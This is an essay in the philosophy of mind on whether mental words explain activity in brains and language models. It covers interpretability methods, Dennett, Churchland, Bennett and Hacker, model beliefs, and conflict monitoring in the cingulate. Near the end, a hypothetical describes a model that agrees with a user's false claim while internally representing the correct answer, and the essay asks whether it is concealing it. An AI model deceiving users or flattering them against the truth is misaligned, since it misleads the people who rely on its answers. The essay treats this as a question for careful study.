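# Whether mental words explain neural activity, in brains and in artificial networks

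## The question and the terms it needs

A neuroscientist may say that a person took more care over a task because her anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, detected conflict between two responses. An AI researcher may say that a language model, an artificial neural network that produces text, answered "no" because it believed a statement was false. Both explain behaviour with a word from everyday talk about minds, but someone could describe the same events without that word, by listing the firing of neurons or the arithmetic inside the network. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether the mental word explains anything that such a description leaves out.

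The disagreement is older than language models and belongs to the philosophy of mind. It concerns mentalistic vocabulary, which includes words such as belief, goal, conflict, fear and decision, whether people apply them to a person, a brain, a brain part or an artificial network. Much of the argument has been about propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case or wanting it to be.

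If the neuroscientist described only the activity, her account would give firing rates in the cingulate, then in regions that control movement, then a slower and more accurate key press. A reader would not learn that the early activity was related to two competing responses, or why it made sense to slow down next. The reader also could not easily see what this episode had in common with another in which different neurons fired during a different task. An engineer who had the full list of the language model's internal numbers could recompute the answer "no" exactly, but she could not tell from the list alone which statement the model's state was about, or whether the model had got it right. Philosophers use the word "content" for what a state is about, and so for what would make it correct or mistaken.

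These look like real losses, but they may be losses only of convenience, and a coarser description without mental words might make up for them.

### Activation patterns and what researchers do with them

All the evidence starts with recording. Neuroscientists place electrodes near neurons and count their electrical spikes, or use a scanner to track changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of the combined activity of many thousands of neurons. Recording from an artificial network is far easier, because software can copy the exact value of every unit. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function to that sum and passes on the output. For example, inputs of 0.5 and 1 with weights of 2 and −0.5 give a sum of 0.5.

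An activation pattern is the list of activity levels of many neurons or artificial units at one moment. Real lists can contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the methods. The example here uses made-up values for a network that has received two words and must output either "is" or "are".

| Words read so far | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
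| The keys | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| The cat | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| The cats | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

In the table, unit 1 minus unit 3 is 0.3 for both singulars and −0.3 for both plurals, although no single unit separates singular from plural. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, and here it would learn this subtraction. A feature is a direction or component in the activations that researchers label with a concept. Going from either singular to its plural changes the activations by (−0.3, 0, +0.3), and a researcher might label that direction "plural".

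A probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers test this by intervening on the network. Ablation means switching a component off and observing how the behaviour changes. Setting unit 1 to zero would be a crude ablation, and misleading, because the probe would then classify all four patterns as plural. A cleaner ablation replaces the values of units 1 and 3 with their average. "The key" and "The keys" then produce the same pattern, (0.35, 0.6, 0.35), so the network can't distinguish them. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations. Adding (−0.3, 0, +0.3) to the pattern for "The key" gives the pattern for "The keys", and a network that relies on these numbers should then continue with "are".

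Millière and Buckner also use grammatical number as their example. They cite an experiment in which Lasri and colleagues erased number information from real language models, which then became worse at matching verbs to subjects. Neuroscientists use rougher versions of these methods. They train classifiers on recordings, silence or damage tissue, and stimulate it with current or light.

None of this requires mental words. "Plural" is a term from grammar, and few people would object to it as a label, but many would object to "believes" or "fears".

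### Levels and stances

People who want to keep the mental word often say that it belongs to a different level of description, a way of describing one system at a chosen degree of detail. The best-known account of such levels is in *Vision* (1982), where the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the procedure it follows and the physical realisation of that procedure. A household thermostat can be described at all three levels. Its task is to keep the room near a set temperature, and an account of the task includes why that is the right thing to do, for instance that the occupants want comfort without wasting fuel. Its procedure is to compare the current temperature with the setting, start the boiler when the room is colder and stop it when the room is warmer. A more sophisticated procedure could do the same task by running the boiler harder the colder the room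 gets. The physical realisation may be a metal strip that bends as it warms and breaks a circuit, or a sensor and a chip, and either could carry out the same procedure.

Marr used a supermarket cash register to show how much we can learn from the "why". Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not change the total, paying for them in two piles should not change it either, and returning an item should cancel its price. Those four conditions define addition, so a person can know what operation the machine should perform, and why, before opening it. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone.

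The number of levels need not be three. Marr's earlier working paper, *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, listed four, with an extra one for committing a procedure to particular mechanisms.

Marr also gave an example of what a description of neural activity might omit. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. Marr supposed that part of the explanation must be a neural circuit with two stable states, but he thought few people would accept an account that never mentioned the two three-dimensional shapes the drawing could depict. That is a fair point about what a good explanation includes, but the missing part may not be mental, because geometry is enough to specify the two shapes.

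The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, one reasons from a thermostat's material state and the laws of nature. Its metal strip will bend as the room warms, for example, and a corroded contact will keep the boiler off. From the design stance, one ignores the thermostat's insides, assumes that it works as its makers intended, and predicts from the dial setting when the boiler will stop. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, applied this stance even to the thermostat, which will turn off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room is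 warm enough.

Attributing a belief to a thermostat doesn't improve prediction, since the design stance predicts its behaviour just as well. Dennett's better example was the chess computer of 1971, which was already too complicated for its own designers to predict from the program. An opponent's best hope was to work out the most rational move and expect the computer to make it. In that early paper, Dennett set aside whether the machine really has beliefs and called the choice of stance pragmatic, since the opponent, the redesigner and the repairman each pick the one that serves their purpose. Ten years later he argued that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". This is a form of interpretationism, the view that a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict its behaviour as rational.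 Dennett added that his view was also a form of realism, because whether the strategy succeeds is an objective matter.

Marr's levels only partly match Dennett's stances. Marr thought a complete understanding needs all three levels, whereas someone making a prediction can pick one stance and ignore the others. The intentional stance also has no counterpart in Marr's scheme. An account of the thermostat's task mentions a goal, but that goal may belong entirely to the people who installed the thermostat.

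Distinguishing levels of description does help against one common but hasty argument, that a language model has no beliefs because it "just" predicts the next word or "just" multiplies matrices. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that almost any intelligent system can be described at several levels. If a complete account of the arithmetic ruled out belief in a model, a complete account of the neurons would rule it out in people. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the related mistake of inferring that a model does nothing but predict the next word because it was trained to do that. Both replies answer an objection to using mental words for models without giving a reason to use them, and Shevlin does not claim to have refuted every other objection.

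### Persons and their parts

Another distinction is between a whole organism and its subsystems. A person feels cold and fetches a coat, while a neuron in her skin fires faster. Shevlin applies Marr's levels to temperature sensing. The task is to monitor whether the surroundings are too hot or too cold, the procedure compares the firing of warm-sensitive and cold-sensitive sensors, and the physical realisation runs from the skin through the spinal cord to the cortex. The feeling of cold appears at none of these levels. Shevlin attributes this to Marr's interest in subsystems, and suggests that psychological description may have its place when the subject is the whole organism.

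Philosophers call states of the whole person personal and states of her parts subpersonal. The cingulate sentence crosses from one to the other because it applies a mental word to a piece of tissue to explain what a woman did. The sentence about the language model applies its mental word to the whole system. Evidence for a personal claim need not be evidence for a subpersonal one, or vice versa. A woman may be torn over a job offer for weeks, but that alone does not show what her cingulate is doing at any given moment. A scientist may also find "conflict" a useful name for a state of the cingulate without supposing that the woman feels any conflict.

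### Four positions

Jerry Fodor held that psychology cannot do without mental terms, because it needs inner states that have content and cause behaviour. Frances Egan treats talk of content as a gloss, a description that helps scientists but is not part of the theory. Paul Churchland argues that everyday mental terms belong to a false theory. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argue that scientists misuse mental terms when they apply them to brains, because the terms make sense only when applied to a whole animal.

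These positions differ on more than one question. Bennett and Hacker would reject the cingulate sentence whatever the recordings showed, while Churchland's view depends on how neuroscience develops. Egan's view lets scientists keep talking as they do. Dennett does not fit neatly under any of the four descriptions, because he keeps the concept of belief but defines it by patterns of behaviour that an observer can predict. According to Millière and Buckner, opinion about beliefs and desires in language models ranges similarly from eliminativism to realism.

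Churchland's position, eliminativism, is the claim that common sense is deeply wrong about the mind and that "some or all" of the mental states it posits do not exist (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Eliminative Materialism*). One could therefore be an eliminativist about belief and still accept that pain exists. Churchland (1981) applied eliminativism to beliefs, desires and related states in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*.

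Churchland first argued that everyday psychology is a theory. People explain one another by means of rough laws that they seldom state. For example, someone who fears that p wants p not to be the case, and someone who believes that p, and that if p then q, will believe that q, barring confusion or distraction. Churchland compared these to laws of physics, such as the one relating a body's acceleration to its mass and the force on it, except that they use relations between propositions rather than numbers. If terms like "belief" get their meaning from such laws, as he thought all theoretical terms do, then the laws may be false and the terms may refer to nothing. A person's certainty that she has beliefs would not show that she has them, just as our ancestors' certainty that they saw the heavens turn did not show that the heavens turn.

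Churchland then assessed everyday psychology as he would any other theory. He argued that it explains little or nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people now apply it to fewer things than when they explained the wind and the sea by their moods. It also shows no sign of fitting into the connected body of theory that biology and neuroscience share. He concluded only that such a theory is a serious candidate for elimination.

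Some of the failures on Churchland's list count against the theory more than others. Hardly anyone cites beliefs to explain how someone catches a ball or why people need sleep, so these may simply fall outside the theory's subject. His point about learning is a stronger objection. If learning consists in storing and rearranging propositional attitudes, it is hard to see how an infant first learns to handle propositional attitudes. Churchland thought this showed that the theory could not even address the most basic kind of learning.

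Churchland expected the defence that mental states are abstract and functional. On this view, they consist in causal roles that many different physical systems could fill, so no theory of neurons could replace them. He answered with a story about alchemists, who held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and fusible. Faced with modern chemistry, a stubborn alchemist could have said that "ensouled by mercury" names a functional state, that of anything disposed to reflect light, melt when heated and combine with other matter in the same state. Since the same argument could have saved a terrible theory, it is not enough on its own to defend mental states. The story does not show that belief is like the alchemists' mercury. Churchland allowed that the right account of cognition might itself be functional, but he denied that it would look much like everyday psychology.

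The most natural reply is that everyday psychology predicts well. Churchland himself granted that ordinary people predict one another with remarkable success. Fodor, whom Shevlin quotes, thought its predictive adequacy was "beyond rational dispute" and that the best explanation was that beliefs and desires really exist as structures in the brain. Dennett pointed out that the predictions take little effort. Almost anyone can explain why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college create and grant degrees whenever it liked, by working out what people would then do and why.

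Churchland replied that this predictive success may owe more to selective application and forced interpretation than to insight. Alchemists also got results, mostly from craft knowledge that owed little to their theory. But people often predict what strangers will do in new situations, where they have no practised craft to rely on, which weakens the comparison. Fodor needs the success to be evidence of matching structures inside the head, but the predictions could succeed without such structures. On Dennett's view, predictive success is itself what makes someone a believer, so people would have beliefs even if neuroscientists found nothing in the brain that resembled one.

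## Is it disguised dualism to say that a brain believes or decides?

Dennett applies words like "believes" to a whole person, but neuroscientists often apply them to her brain. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists examples. Francis Crick says that the brain believes, Gerald Edelman that it interprets, Colin Blakemore that it knows, and Antonio Damasio that it makes decisions. Most neuroscientists today reject dualism, René Descartes's view that a person consists of a body and an immaterial mind that act on each other. Some critics think this wording reintroduces dualism, and they have two different complaints.

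Bennett and Hacker complain that the brain has taken over the job of Descartes's soul. The neuroscientists Liad Mudrik and Uri Maoz complain that some of their colleagues write as if a person and her brain were two parties who could disagree. Only Bennett and Hacker's complaint applies to "the brain decides which arm to move", but both complaints apply to "my brain decided before I did".

### The brain in place of the soul

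In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003; second edition 2022), Bennett and Hacker used the term "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, for the error of ascribing to part of an animal something that only the whole animal can intelligibly have. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) compares this to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly or that a single wheel in a clock keeps time. Some mental words do apply to parts, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch. Anthony Kenny had made a similar complaint in 1971 under the name "homunculus fallacy", and Aristotle had said that it is better to say that a man learns or thinks than that his soul does.

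In Bennett and Hacker's account, leading neuroscientists of the first two generations of the twentieth century, such as Charles Sherrington, John Eccles and Wilder Penfield, were open dualists. Their successors stopped believing in an immaterial mind, but they ascribed to the brain much the same mental attributes that Descartes had ascribed to the mind, and kept his picture of how thought leads to action. Bennett and Hacker call this brain-body dualism.

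Their argument against it runs roughly as follows.

1. A sentence can be true, and so can explain something, only if it makes sense.
2. A psychological word makes sense only where speakers agree on the grounds for applying it. For "believes" and "decides" those grounds include behaviour, and this link is part of what the words mean, not a correlation that somebody discovered.
3. So it makes sense to say that a thing believes or decides only if it makes sense to describe that thing as behaving in ways that show belief or decision.
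4. A brain does not speak, point, search or hesitate. The person does.
5. So "her brain believes that the cat is under the sofa", in the ordinary sense of the words, is neither true nor false.
6. So it explains nothing about what she does.

The conclusion depends mostly on the second premise, and Bennett and Hacker have a decent argument for it. A scientist who wants to know which neural activity goes with pain must first pick out people who are in pain. She does not yet know which activity to look for, so she has to start from what people do and say. This view differs from behaviourism, which holds that being in pain consists in behaving in certain ways, because Bennett and Hacker agree that someone may be in pain and hide it. They require only that it make sense to describe her as showing pain.

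None of the six steps mentions Descartes. The charge of dualism needs the further claim that explaining a woman's belief by her brain's belief copies Descartes's form of explanation, in which an inner thing thinks and its thinking accounts for the person's. Since the brain is physical, the charge can only concern the form of the explanation. A neuroscientist could therefore answer it by explaining how the brain thinks.

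### Weaker words and simpler agents

Dennett conceded that brains do not have beliefs in the full sense. But he thought scientists had discovered empirically that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding. He thought this likeness justified stretching the words. A small child can "sort of believe" that her father is a doctor without much idea of what doctors are. In the same way, Dennett said, part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door a few feet ahead.

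He also explained when positing an inner agent harms an explanation. *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism* (Balderas Rosas, 2014) presents his account as a procedure. The scientist describes a task in mental terms, divides it among subsystems with simpler tasks, and repeats the division until a mechanism can do each one. No subsystem may have the whole ability that the theory is meant to explain.

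Suppose we explain how someone recognises a friend in a crowd by saying that a part of the brain recognises the friend. We still have to explain how that part does it. But suppose that one part picks out face-shaped regions of the scene, another compares each region with stored measurements, and a third signals the closest match. None of these parts can recognise a friend alone. The comparing can be broken down further into subtracting one number from another, which a simple circuit can do. At that level the explanation no longer uses mental words, and the regress of agents inside agents ends. The conflict-monitoring model of the cingulate is an attempt to remove a homunculus in this way.

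Neither part of the reply persuaded Bennett and Hacker. The child may have a shaky grasp of what a doctor is, but she says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. If she sees the cat run under the sofa, she goes over to look. A part of a brain can do none of this, even in a rudimentary way. They joke that a brain sort of believes only in the sense that it is sort of an ocean, since it has waves. They also ask whether a sort-of belief gives part of the brain a reason to act, or only a sort of reason for a sort of action.

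The ocean joke is unfair, because a likeness is useful in science when it lets someone predict something, and no one has learnt how a brain works from its resemblance to the sea. But it is reasonable to ask what follows from a likeness. A person who decides to take a job has usually considered alternatives, has reasons, and can be asked to defend them. A scientist who writes that a group of neurons decides should be able to say which of these also apply to the neurons. Often she means only that activity builds up to a threshold and a movement follows, in which case the word "decides" adds little to that description.

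Bennett and Hacker's best example is the split brain. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. In experiments, a patient's left hand may respond to a picture that only the right half received, while the patient gives a mistaken account of what the hand is doing. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained this by saying that one half does not know what the other sees, and so makes up an interpretation. Bennett and Hacker reply that the cut and the different functions of the two halves already explain as much as anyone has explained, and that saying a hemisphere knows or is ignorant only redescribes the behaviour.

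One can drop "knows" here without losing much, and say instead that information about the picture reached the regions that control the left hand but not those that control speech. But this description still refers to information about a picture, which a list of firing rates would not include. Bennett and Hacker deny that brains contain information in the way books do, because a code needs people who agree on its conventions. They allow only that one can derive information from a brain, as one can derive the history of the weather from tree rings. This weaker sense of "information" may be enough for the split-brain case, provided that the activity correlated with the picture also guided the hand.

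The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether extending words beyond their ordinary use helps science. Balderas Rosas lists four uses that Bennett and Hacker permit: a derived sense, an extension by analogy, a word that merely sounds the same, and a metaphor. In an endnote to their reply, they praise the analogy between electricity and flowing water because it produced a mathematical theory that scientists could test. They complain that Dennett's extended uses have produced nothing comparable, whereas Dennett thought such talk had already led to excellent research. An argument about which uses make sense cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns what neuroscience has achieved.

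### Searle and Figdor

The philosopher John Searle objected to the second premise. He said that Bennett and Hacker were "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", that is, with what exists (quoted in James Sage's review of *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007), the volume that collects the exchange). In his view, we rely on behaviour to decide when to say that someone is conscious, but that behaviour is not the consciousness itself. Searle thought that consciousness happens in the brain, as digestion happens in the stomach.

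Bennett and Hacker answered that they had never confused evidence for pain with pain. Their claim was about which sentences make sense, which they said must be settled before asking which are true. They also asked Searle which experiment had shown that consciousness belongs to the brain. In their view, experiments can show only that certain brain states accompany an animal's being conscious. They added that one can see digestion by opening a stomach, but to see thinking one should watch a chess player.

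Sage finds this last argument laughable, and it is weak, because many processes in an organ can't be seen by opening it. His own comparison is no stronger. He suggests that Bennett and Hacker would once have called it nonsense to say that the heart pumps blood, but nobody ever reserved the word "pump" for whole animals.

Searle does find a gap in Bennett and Hacker's argument, though. Even if people must learn the word "conscious" from the behaviour of whole animals, it doesn't follow that the word can never apply to anything else. Bennett and Hacker themselves say that speakers could agree to call a brain conscious when it is in the state that goes with a conscious person. They see no use in this convention, but that doesn't make it nonsensical.

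Carrie Figdor defends Literalism, the view that psychological words apply literally to brains and their parts because science has revised what the words mean. In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), she argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards, and that neuroscientists who know of it do not endorse it. The criticism rests on how competent speakers talk, so if the people who know most about neurons say that neurons decide, their usage is some evidence of what the word now means.

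Mathematical models make the idea of revision easier to grasp. If one equation describes how evidence builds up to a choice in a person, a fly and a small population of cells, a scientist might conclude that she has found out what deciding is, as chemists found out what water is, and that earlier speakers knew it only from its most familiar case.

But the same equation can fit very different things. The mathematics of evidence building up to a threshold also describes a particle drifting through a fluid until it hits a wall, and no one thinks the particle decides anything. So a defender of Literalism has to say what else the cells share with the person. Bennett and Hacker also have some evidence for their view. The neuroscientist J. Z. Young wrote that the brain contains knowledge just as books and computers do, which suggests that he meant "knowledge" in its everyday sense.

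Bennett and Hacker have not shown that a sentence such as "the cingulate detects conflict" is meaningless, because they allow words to take on new and extended uses and can't tell in advance which ones will prove fruitful. They are still right that a scientist who applies a mental word to part of a brain must explain what the word means there, and must not draw conclusions that depend on its everyday meaning. The charge of disguised dualism applies only to theories that leave an inner agent unexplained, and for those the older complaint about homunculi is more accurate.

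### "My brain knew before I did"

In *Me & My Brain*, Mudrik and Maoz (2014) acknowledge a debt to Bennett and Hacker but describe a narrower error, which they call the double-subject fallacy. A writer commits it by treating the brain and the whole person as two independent subjects that can be in different psychological states at the same time and even act on each other. For example, "her brain knew before she did" implies that her brain knew something while she did not.

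This comes closer to dualism in the usual sense, because the writer counts two sets of mental states. Dennett's defence of the word "knows", in a weakened sense, would not help here, because even if part of a brain can sort of know something, that does not make it a second party to a woman's decisions.

Maoz, Sita and colleagues (2019), in *Does It Matter Whether You or Your Brain Did It?*, show how easily writers could avoid the fallacy. They suggest replacing the claim that the brain knows our decisions before we do with the claim that decision processes run unconsciously before we have conscious access to them. The new wording describes an earlier and a later process in one person. Mudrik and Maoz take the original wording as a sign that dualist intuitions still influence scientists. But if such a simple change removes the brain as a second subject, many writers may have meant nothing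 more than the corrected sentence.

Mudrik and Maoz also suspected that people who hear that a man's brain made him do something may think of the brain as an outside force and blame him less. Maoz and colleagues tested this in three online experiments. In the first, 609 participants read about Jim, who had hit Bob with his car and faced a charge of assault with intent to kill. One version made Jim look guilty (he had shouted that he was going to kill Bob), another made him look innocent (he had braked and cried out), and a third left the matter open. Every participant also read that a brain area associated with aggression was unusually active in Jim. Half then read that Jim's brain made him have aggressive feelings and that he often struggled with his brain. The other half read that Jim had aggressive feelings and often struggled with himself.

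Participants rated Jim's guilt from 1 to 7. The average was 4.28 with the double-subject wording and 4.56 without it, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how probable the data are with and without a real effect, was inconclusive but slightly favoured no effect. The wording made no difference to the jail sentences participants recommended.

The researchers then registered plans for two larger experiments before running them. One used a new story, about a flower pot that falls from a window. The average was 3.34 with the double-subject wording and 3.28 without it. The paper's abstract gives the planned sample of 1,794, but the methods section reports 1,897 participants in the final analysis. The researchers had excluded most of the 6,537 people they recruited, under rules they later called too strict, but the result was the same when they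 included everyone. The other experiment repeated the car story with 1,810 participants. The average was 4.09 with the double-subject wording and 4.15 without it, and the data were about 15 times more probable if the wording had no effect than if it had one.

So the first result was probably a false positive. The experiments were well suited to detecting a small effect of these sentences, but the comparison was narrow, because both groups read about an overactive brain area and "struggles with himself" also divides Jim in a way. The researchers tested only how the wording affects judgements of guilt, so it may still confuse readers about the science.

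Other work suggests that people respond more to the kind of cause they read about than to the grammar. *Idea Technology and Ideology* reports a study in which a brain condition only weakly linked to violence excused an offender more than severe childhood abuse strongly linked to it. In follow-up interviews, participants spoke as if the real person had not been in charge. In *Unable or Unwilling to Exercise Self-control?* (2018), participants rated an impulsive offender less at fault for using only half the normal amount of self-control when they read a neurobiological description (2.50 on average) than when they read a cognitive one (3.23). But brain language did not always excuse him, since participants were slightly less inclined to think that he had not really wanted to offend when the text attributed self-control to the brain rather than to the self.

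### Who is assuming two things?

People who ask whether mental words explain anything beyond the neural facts can also be accused of dualism, since they may seem to assume that there is something beyond those facts. Balderas Rosas raises a version of this objection to Dennett's method, which replaces psychological words with non-psychological ones as the inner agents get simpler. The method is covertly dualist if the two sets of words stand for two kinds of thing, but the replacement achieves nothing if there is no difference between them. She answers that the words mark two ways of looking at one system, either as a pattern in the behaviour of the whole or as the jobs of its parts.

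An example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews supports her. A woman signing her name might be paying a bill, giving an autograph or witnessing a will, and the neural firing that moves her hand may be the same each time. Saying that she witnessed a will adds information that a description of the firing leaves out. The added facts concern the document, the law and her reasons for signing, and explaining them doesn't require a second substance.

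This suggests a test for dualism, which is to ask whether the woman's belief could have been different if every physical fact were the same, including her surroundings and her past as well as her brain. Anyone who says yes is treating the belief as something separate from the physical facts, and not just as another description of them. It isn't dualism to say only that her neurons alone don't determine what she believes, or that her belief would be hard to see from a list of physical facts. The people in this dispute who call mental words useful mostly make only these weaker claims. Some of their opponents share an assumption with the dualist, since a critic who says that beliefs are unreal because the brain contains only neurons assumes that a real belief would have to be something separate.

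Exposing hidden dualism also doesn't settle whether to accept or reject dualism. Mind Matters' *Neuroscience Must Be Dualist, Whether or Not "Science" Allows It* (2023) quotes Riccardo Manzotti and Paolo Moderato, who claim that most neuroscientists' implicit assumptions lead to some sort of dualism. The article uses their claim to argue for dualism, whereas Bennett and Hacker make a similar claim to get rid of it.

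### Who holds a language model's belief?

A language model, unlike a person, has no obvious whole to which beliefs would belong. David Chalmers (2025), Goldstein and Lederman (2025) and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) have all discussed which entity would hold them. The candidates include the trained network (the fixed set of numbers that training produced), a single running conversation, and the character that the network plays in that conversation.

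Even in simple cases, the beliefs we might attribute to a trained network differ from those we might attribute to a conversation with it. Suppose a user mentions that her sister is called Ana, and ten minutes later the model suggests a present for Ana. In ordinary use, what she types doesn't change the trained network, which is also handling thousands of other conversations that don't mention Ana. If anything believes that the sister is called Ana, it is the conversation or a character in it. By contrast, the network will answer that Paris is the capital of France in almost any conversation, so it seems natural to attribute that belief to the network itself.

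Suppose a user asks the model to play a physician of 1840, who declares that bad air causes cholera. Within the fiction, the physician believes this. The network does not seem to, since it names a bacterium whenever someone asks plainly. It is harder to say what the conversation believes, because it contains the instruction to play a part, and if the user ends the role-play, the next answer will probably name the bacterium. An interpretationist would attribute the belief to the physician, the network or the conversation, depending on whose behaviour is best predicted by a single consistent set of beliefs. The choice may differ from one belief to another.

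Bennett and Hacker thought it a mistake to ascribe psychological properties to computers, but not a mereological one, because a computer is not part of an animal. In 2006 they said that computers cannot literally calculate, since calculating requires a grasp of concepts and rules. But they credited the child with a belief partly because she asserts things and answers questions, and a language model's output looks much like that. They could reply that the model does not live or act as a child does. Still, their behavioural criterion supports ascribing a belief to a model in conversation far more than to a prefrontal cortex or a single layer of the network.

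The same issue arises when researchers are tempted to write that a model knows something but does not say it. Suppose a user insists that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, while a probe decodes "Canberra" from the middle layers. Mudrik and Maoz's remedy works well here. The researcher can write that the middle layers carry the correct answer and that the later layers, which select the next word, do not use it. If that is all she meant, "knows" was only shorthand for a description of two processes in one network.

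She may mean something stronger, that the model is concealing the answer. That would still involve only one subject, as when a person lies, but it needs better evidence than a probe. It would help if the model told the user that Australia's capital was Sydney but, in the same conversation, planned the user's visit to the national parliament with a flight to Canberra.

When the researcher writes that the network knows something but the character will not say it, she introduces two subjects. This is harmless if she means it as she would of an actor and a role, and has separate evidence for each. For the physician of 1840, she has the network's answers in other conversations and the character's lines in this one. She commits a double-subject fallacy if her only evidence is the activity behind one answer and she divides that activity between a knower and a speaker who supposedly conflict.

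## Conflict in the anterior cingulate cortex, a mental word with an equation

Scientists who apply a mental word to part of a brain need to say what it means there, and they have defined "conflict" in the anterior cingulate cortex with an equation. We can therefore ask what the word explains once we have the equation. The definition also makes the claim precise enough for rivals to challenge.

Much of the evidence comes from the Stroop task, in which a participant sees the name of a colour and has to say what colour the letters are. People answer more slowly when the word "red" appears in green letters (an incongruent trial) than when it appears in red letters (a congruent trial). The usual explanation is that people read the word automatically, which prompts the answer "red" while they are trying to say "green".

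### What brings control into play

People adjust to the Stroop task as they go. The word interferes most in the first one or two trials of a block, and less when incongruent trials are common. Psychologists attribute such adjustments to cognitive control, their name for the processes that set up attention and action to suit a task. Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001), in *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, complained that most theories explained what control does but not what engages it. Without such an account, they wrote, control remains "a sort of homunculus that 'just knows' when to intercede". They wanted to know what engages control, what adjusts its strength, and what lets it weaken once a task becomes easy.

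Their answer begins with interference. Someone who tries to type from dictation while reading a different text aloud does both badly, because each activity triggers responses meant for the other. Many psychologists think that control exists largely to prevent this. If so, interference is a sign that control is too weak, and the brain doesn't have to predict that a task will be hard. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne had linked conflict to shifts of attention by 1960, but later theorists mostly assumed the link without testing it.

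### From a definition to a number

Botvinick and colleagues defined conflict as "the simultaneous activation of incompatible representations". In their network models, each possible response has its own unit, and negative weights connect units for mutually exclusive responses, so activity in one reduces activity in the other. Conflict in these models is therefore simultaneous activity in units that inhibit each other.

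Berlyne had listed three requirements for a measure of conflict. It should rise with the activation of the competing representations, it should rise with their number, and it should be greatest when they are equally active. His own measure multiplied average activation by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, but to use it one must first turn activity levels into probabilities. Botvinick and colleagues instead took a quantity that John Hopfield had defined in 1982, the energy of a network:

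E = −Σi Σj ai aj wij

Here ai and aj are the activities of two units, and wij is the weight of the connection between them. The formula multiplies these three numbers for every pair, adds the results and reverses the sign. Both sums run over all the units, so each pair counts twice. Some writers halve the total, which changes the scale but not how values compare. For two units connected by a weight of −1, the formula reduces to twice the product of their activities.

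| Activity of "green" unit | Activity of "red" unit | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

When only one response is active, there is no conflict, however strong that response is. When the two activities add up to 1, energy is greatest at an even split. Adding a third competing unit also raises the energy, which is 1.5 when all three units are at 0.5 and inhibit one another.

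The second and third rows show a weakness in the measure. In the second row "green" has nearly won, while in the third neither response leads, yet both get 0.18, because the measure rises with the strength of the competing responses as well as with how closely matched they are. Botvinick and colleagues described several other ways to measure conflict and said there was too little data to show which one the brain uses.

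### Three tasks and no new parameters

To test the idea, they took three models from earlier work and added one monitoring unit to each. Its activity equals the energy among the units that compete to be the answer. They kept the models' original settings and used the same formula in all three, so they described their simulations of cingulate activity as having no free parameters, meaning nothing they could adjust to improve the fit. But they still chose which models to use and where in each model to measure, and they acknowledged that all three models share assumptions with their own theory.

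In the Stroop model, the colour of the letters activates one answer and the word activates another. Energy was higher on incongruent trials than on congruent trials or neutral ones, in which the stimulus does not name a colour. Brain scans had also shown the most cingulate activity on incongruent trials.

In stem completion, the participant sees the beginning of a word, such as FI, and may complete it in any way that fits, so no habitual wrong answer has to be held back. But in a model with a unit for each four-letter word, those two letters partly activate the units for FISH, FIND, FINE and FIRE, which all inhibit one another. Botvinick and colleagues gave the model 20 words, either whole or with only the first two letters. Whole words caused a small, brief rise in energy, and stems caused a much larger and longer one. The model sometimes got stuck in a tie between two words, so the researchers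 repeated the simulation with a change that prevented ties, and the difference remained.

The third task, used to study errors, was the Eriksen flanker task, in which participants see a row of letters such as SSHSS and press a button for the middle one. Random noise in the model sometimes activates the wrong response early, and the model makes that response before the middle letter has had its full effect. The letter then keeps activating the correct response, so for a short time both are active. In 500 simulated trials, energy was higher and lasted longer on errors, and it peaked just after the response. Scalp electrodes pick up a negative voltage at about the same point, peaking 100 to 150 milliseconds after the muscles begin to move, and researchers usually trace it to the cingulate.

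The simulation reproduces that voltage without comparing the response with the right answer, though describing the voltage as the brain noticing its mistake would suggest such a comparison. Nozari (2020), in *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?*, applies conflict monitoring to how speakers catch their own mistakes, and likens such a monitor to a smoke detector, which can signal a probable fire without any knowledge of what a fire is. Some people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage, reject a word they have just said even though they can't supply the right one. In data that Nozari cites, such rejections were more common for errors of meaning (38%) than for errors of sound (8%).

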